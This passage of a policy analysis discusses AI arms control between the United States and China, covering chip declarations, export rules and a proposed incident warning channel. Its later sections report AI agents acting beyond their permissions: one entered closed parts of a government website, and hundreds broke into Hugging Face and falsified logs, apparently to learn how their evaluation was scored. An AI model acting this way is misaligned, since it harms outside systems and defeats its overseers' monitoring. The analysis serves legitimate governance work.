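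A standing body could instead lower the limit on training regularly. But each lower limit would be a new restriction, not the kind of procedure the SCC could settle without ratification. Unless the treaty gave the body this power from the start, every adjustment would go back to the US Senate. The negotiators could write a formula into the treaty, such as dividing the limit each year by the measured gain in efficiency, and leave only the measurement to the technical body. Governments would then argue about the measurement, but experts can at least work on that question.

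### Private owners and copied models

Private ownership of most AI chips and models weakens the comparison with nuclear arms control less than it seems to. Many critics point out that governments owned the missiles in the SALT treaties, but private firms made missile parts, and ABACC inspects civilian plants whose operators keep the books. Belfield estimates that a system for the largest models would have to deal with only 5 to 10 companies, and their governments can regulate them. It would be harder for governments to check each other's enforcement, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that they did not examine how the United States and China would do this. Without such checks, China would have to take an American official's word that a company had passed its inspection.

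Copying is a more serious problem because a model, unlike a missile, can be copied by sending a file. A stolen model works as well as the original, and no one can recall a model that its developer has published. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which both took more than 10²⁴ operations to train, so the proposed ban would have come too late for them.

Supporters of compute limits reply that chips cannot be copied, so someone with a stolen model still needs a large data centre to serve millions of users or train the next version. That is true, and it is the best argument for counting chips rather than models. But counting chips does not help against a small group that needs to run only one copy for a few weeks. The only protection against such a group is to keep the weights from leaving the data centre. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had security good enough to stop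 a criminal gang or an insider, let alone a state.

### A declaration as a target list

China has a more immediate reason not to declare anything. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on AI chips, in force since 19 November. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or certain other countries. Earlier controls covered shipments, so Chinese companies could rent chips in Southeast Asia that they could not buy.

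The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). By the illustration's figures, these would use less than 1 MW and perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. Satellites would not find so few chips, so the rule relies on paperwork. Data centres must check who owns their customers, and a refusal to provide information counts as a warning sign. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with exceptions for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list.

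If China now declared its chips and data centres honestly to a joint body, it would lose access to chips. A total higher than its legal imports and its own production could explain would be an admission of smuggling, and a list of the foreign data centres that its companies use would show American officials which licences to refuse. A false declaration would ruin the agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union never had this problem, since neither depended on the other for its missiles.

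Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt that a location device on an American chip reports only what the treaty says it should. Washington reportedly hid trackers in some shipments to catch diversion, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

To limit the damage, the parties could declare totals without locations, as in the SALT II data base, although totals are harder to check. A joint secretariat could hold the detailed lists and tell the governments only whether the lists add up. Chips could report their region but not their building. The United States could also promise not to use declarations to enforce its export controls. That promise would be nearly impossible to verify because officials cannot forget a list they have seen, so it would be better not to show it to them.

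Baker and colleagues suggest a more attractive bargain, in which China would gain chips by declaring them. If inspectors could verify how a country uses its chips, the United States would have less need to block their export entirely, and American companies could sell more. Trump suggested in a November interview that Nvidia's Blackwell chips might go on sale to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. But he did not tie this to inspections, and he told other leaders at the APEC summit that week that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new rule.

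Some of the information may become available anyway. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. These disclosures would go to the Malaysian government, not to China or the United States, but they would create records that a future inspector could ask to see.

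## AI incidents: warnings, thresholds and the US-China channel

By November 2026 the United States and China had agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but not to declare any of their chips to each other. Warnings reveal less than an inventory of chips, and a government has to send them only when something has gone wrong. The planned channel for AI incidents had not yet been set up, and was recorded only in one sentence of each government's account of a summit.

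### From Geneva to the Washington summit

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must remain under human control (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Neither government can check whether the other keeps this promise, because launch procedures are among any nuclear power's most closely guarded secrets.

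Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026 put AI back on the US-China agenda. Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) said the visit had moved AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for talks. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists hosted at Stanford, described the promise of the newly announced channels as uncertain.

On 20 September, at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026) adds, citing Reuters, that they did not discuss American export controls on chips. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade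 consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only under that mechanism, because officials had already met on AI in Geneva.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The table compares the White House wording, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the Chinese text in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

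| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Trump wants American documents to say "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. He said Xi liked the term too. Beijing answered only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and kept writing "AI". The two governments probably mean the same technology, but an American official who wanted to avoid sending a warning could argue that an ordinary model is not superintelligent, and nothing in the published texts would contradict him. The dispute over "heavy" missiles also began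 over wording, because only one side had defined the term.

According to the Chinese text, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If an AI agent broke into a military network, officials would need to know which of the two lines to use.

### What happened in November

Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to use the next round to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology. China's public summary listed neither subject, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

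It is unclear whether the dialogue then met. As of 17 November, the governments had still not announced a separate date for it. Trump and Xi talked in Shenzhen two days later, during the Asia-Pacific summit. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language account, Xi called for guarding against AI safety risks and keeping AI under human control, and Trump named superintelligence as a field for cooperation, along with farm products and energy. The account does not mention a session of the dialogue or the incident channel.

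The Korea Times had suggested in September that the "next exchange" might simply mean the leaders' meeting. If so, both governments kept to the schedule, but two presidents with Taiwan and trade on their agenda were unlikely to work out a message format.

The Shenzhen meeting produced two other statements about AI. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted by Rediff (2026). No written statement included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz noted that Washington had not explained whether a commander must confirm every strike or only approve the operation as a whole.

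Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody had said what the joint guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The two presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for relations in general, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Their next meeting was due in Miami in December, so officials had little time to work out the details.

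### What counts as an incident

InfoCom, a Greek technology site, noted after the Washington summit that the channel had no start date and that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it or what information the governments would share. By mid-November Bessent had added that warnings should be swift.

His phrase about national security is the only official hint of a threshold. Two specialists suggested other thresholds in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

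The choice matters a great deal, as the next table shows. Its first two rows resemble real incidents from 2026, except that each victim is in the other country.

| Incident | Threat to national security (Bessent) | Unauthorised access (Triolo) | Serious harm (Chan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent opens non-public files on a government health statistics site | Arguable | Yes | No |
| Hundreds of agents break into a company that hosts AI models | Probably | Yes | Arguable |
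| Agent accidentally shuts down a hospital | Probably | Yes | Yes |

Bessent's test would leave the most discretion to the sender, since every government decides for itself what threatens national security. Triolo's is the easiest to apply because the owner of a system usually knows whom it has authorised. It would also produce the most messages, which could help, because staff who handle minor notices every month will know what to do with a serious one.

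The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, which the United States and China have both joined, is a useful precedent. It was adopted in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It requires a warning when a radioactive release has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. Reporting other nuclear accidents is voluntary. A similar rule for AI could require a warning whenever a system acts without permission on computers in the other country, and keep the reporting of domestic accidents voluntary.

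### Who answers, and how soon

Triolo said each side would probably need technical staff for this work, perhaps in its existing AI safety institution or in a new regulator. So far, economic officials have led the talks. China's commerce ministry said in September that it would handle follow-up work under the trade consultation mechanism.

Using this mechanism helped the two sides start quickly because Bessent and He already met regularly. It could also expose the channel to any tariff dispute. The trade truce was due to expire on 10 November, and the two governments had extended it by only two months. China suspended the maritime talks in 2022 over Taiwan, which was outside their remit, and it could just as easily stop answering an AI line run by the trade negotiators.

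The United States has at least one ready-made alternative, its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. Its duty officers are not AI specialists, but they would only have to send the message and telephone someone who is.

"Swift" sets no deadline, and nothing public obliges the receiving government to acknowledge a warning, share its own evidence or hold off retaliating while it investigates. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worried that without shared criteria for sending a warning and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

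Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, both leaders should be told quickly. An incident channel therefore also needs a rule for when a duty officer may alert a president immediately, even at night.

### Eighty-four days

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened files on an Australian government website with statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI said that during an internal training and evaluation exercise the model had entered parts of the site closed to the public, and that the company had found no evidence that the model accessed individual patients' records. The Australian government learned of the incident on 10 September, 84 days later.

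Suppose that the website had been Chinese, that the incident channel was already running, and that OpenAI had told the American government on the same day. The warning might have gone like this:

1. On 18 June, the agent opens the files.
2. OpenAI notices at some point and investigates.
3. On 10 September, OpenAI reports to the American government.
4. Within six hours, an American officer puts the report into the agreed format and sends it.
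5. Within another hour, a Chinese officer acknowledges it and alerts the operator of the website, who searches the access logs.

The process takes 84 days and seven hours. If the two governments cut their share from seven hours to one, the warning would arrive 0.3 percent sooner. When it arrives, the operator has to look for traces almost three months old, and some operators will have deleted their logs.

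A reporting deadline for companies would help more, but it normally runs from discovery. The 84 days include the time OpenAI took to notice the access and the time that then passed before the Australian government heard of it. If we assume for illustration that OpenAI discovered the access after 60 days, on 17 August, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 20 August, three weeks earlier than it came. The rule would not have shortened the first 60 days, which depend on how closely a company monitors its own agents. A treaty cannot easily improve that monitoring, although the parties could agree to require companies to keep and regularly review records of what their agents do on the internet.

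A company can also warn the victim directly, which may be faster than any line between governments. But a Chinese hospital that receives an email from an American AI company about an intrusion has good reason to suspect fraud. An official message could at least confirm that the email was genuine.

### What companies must tell their governments

Triolo's first condition for the channel was that both countries require their major AI companies to report serious incidents. Parts of such a system exist, but they do not fit together well.

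California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Medicare access would probably not have qualified. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Because the reports go to a state office, a duty officer in Washington could not rely on seeing them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

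China's rules set much shorter deadlines but have a different purpose. Under its national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, network operators must report the more serious incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure must do so within one hour. These duties apply most clearly to an operator whose own systems are harmed, and are less suited to a developer whose model breaks into someone else's.

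If an American AI agent broke into an important Chinese network, Beijing might know within hours that it had been attacked, while Washington might not learn for two weeks or more that an American company was responsible. That delay would be dangerous in a crisis, because China would be looking for an attacker before the United States could explain what had happened. The channel therefore needs to carry questions as well as warnings. A Chinese officer could describe the intrusion and ask whether any American developer recognised it, and American officials could then telephone the few companies able to run such agents. Article XIII of the ABM Treaty is a precedent for asking without accusing, because it allowed the parties to raise situations that might be considered "ambiguous".

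### An intrusion that looked like an attack

During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and falsified logs to hide what they were doing, according to VOA. The break-in shows how hard it would be to answer questions about such an incident.

The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Hugging Face therefore knew about the attack for at least four days without this explanation.

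If the victim had been a Chinese company, investigators there would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders covering their tracks, and might have traced them to an American firm. This would have suggested a deliberate operation. Yet METR, which investigated the agents' behaviour, concluded in August that the agents seemed to have broken in mainly to understand how the software scoring their evaluation worked. The victim's logs would not have made that obvious, and the best evidence was in OpenAI's records of the exercise.

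Sisson divides AI incidents into accidents during research and deliberate attacks. But the receiving government sees the same intrusion in both cases and has to rely on the sender to say which it was. A government that had ordered an attack could claim it was a research accident.

A warning would be more believable if it came before the victim complained, because early disclosure puts the sender at a disadvantage, as it did when the Soviets admitted in 1976 that their dismantling was late. The warning could also list times and network addresses that the victim can check against its own logs, ideally including some that the victim had missed. The intrusion should stop when the sender says it has. None of this proves that nobody ordered the intrusion, but an attacker would have to give up a good deal to keep up that pretence.

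The sender could also transmit a hash of the developer's logs with its first warning, so that investigators who saw the logs weeks later could confirm that nobody had rewritten them in the meantime. (They could not exclude that someone had falsified them before the first message, which is a reason to want the hash early.)

### A minimum message

A first warning has to be short enough to send before the investigation is over. Five items would be enough, and most have some precedent in earlier agreements.

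| Item | Content | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| System | Developer, type of model, whether in testing or public use | Arms control notifications name the type of weapon; nothing equivalent for AI models |
| Time | First and last known activity, and when the developer noticed | The 1986 convention requires the time of a nuclear accident |
| Targets | Networks or organisations reached in the receiving country | Missile launch notices give the planned area of impact |
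| Containment | Whether the activity has stopped, and how | The 1971 accidents agreement requires efforts to make a weapon involved in an incident harmless |
| Contact | A technical officer available at any hour | The 1986 convention requires contact points that are always available |

The sender should also give the message a reference number and state whether the facts are suspected or confirmed. In a case like Hugging Face, a first message on 20 July could have identified the company and reported that agents from an American developer's internal test had probably entered its systems between 11 and 13 July, that the developer was containing them, and that a named officer could answer questions. It would not have needed to explain how the agents got in.

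Containment is the item with the weakest precedent. A crew can disarm a weapon whose location everyone knows, but an agent may have left software running on other people's machines or copied data to a place its developer has not found. The sender should therefore report what it has done, such as cutting the agents' network access at a stated time, and avoid declaring the incident over. Later messages under the same reference number could correct the first one.

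The explanation can come later, in a joint review. The navies' annual reviews and the 30-day explanations in the 1985 understanding on air defence are precedents. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their reports on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI identified its agents, so a first review within 45 days looks feasible. An annual meeting could follow, to look for patterns and adjust the thresholds.

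No earlier agreement gave foreign officials access to the internal logs of a private software company. The reviewers could probably work from a summary by an outside investigator such as METR, though China might not trust an American organisation and could want to appoint its own expert. Even this arrangement may be too ambitious. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most the current relationship would allow.

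### Reasons not to send a warning

The strongest reason not to send a warning is that it shows the other side what an American or Chinese model can do, and it may reveal the flaw that the model exploited. A 2021 Chinese rule requires makers of network products to report security flaws to the industry ministry within two days, and American officials might fear that Chinese intelligence would soon exploit any flaw described in a warning. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

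The minimum message limits this risk by leaving out methods. It also goes to the country whose systems the agent entered, which may already have evidence of the intrusion in its own logs. A duty officer could be as vague about a model as Graybeal was about American satellites. A victim that has noticed nothing needs the warning most, but the sender also reveals more by warning it, because the victim then learns both that it is vulnerable and that the sender's model found the hole.

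False warnings are less of a problem if the format allows for them. If a company blames its own AI agent for something a criminal group did, a government that sent a warning marked "suspected" can withdraw it the next day without embarrassment. Deliberate lies are more dangerous. A written claim at least gives the other side something specific to test. The Soviet claim that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for space tracking could be tested in this way, but the Soviets maintained it publicly for six years. Governments should treat a warning as evidence to check, and keep their own defences running while they check it.

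The last objection is that the other side may not answer. China did not take American calls in the crises of 2001 and 2023. A warning about an incident can be useful even if no official is ready to discuss it, and an automatic receipt would show that it had arrived. A question about an unexplained intrusion is harder, because silence could mean that the other government is still investigating, that its officials have no instructions, or that it is hiding something. The two sides could agree to reply within, say, 12 hours and to accept "we do not know yet" as an answer, so that an officer could send it without asking the leadership.

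The United States would also depend on the channel more than China would. American incidents tend to become public eventually, through company reports, journalists and congressional inquiries, so China could learn a good deal about them without the channel. Chinese incidents are easier to keep quiet. American negotiators therefore have reason to ask for a duty to warn that leaves Beijing little discretion, at least for incidents that reach American systems.
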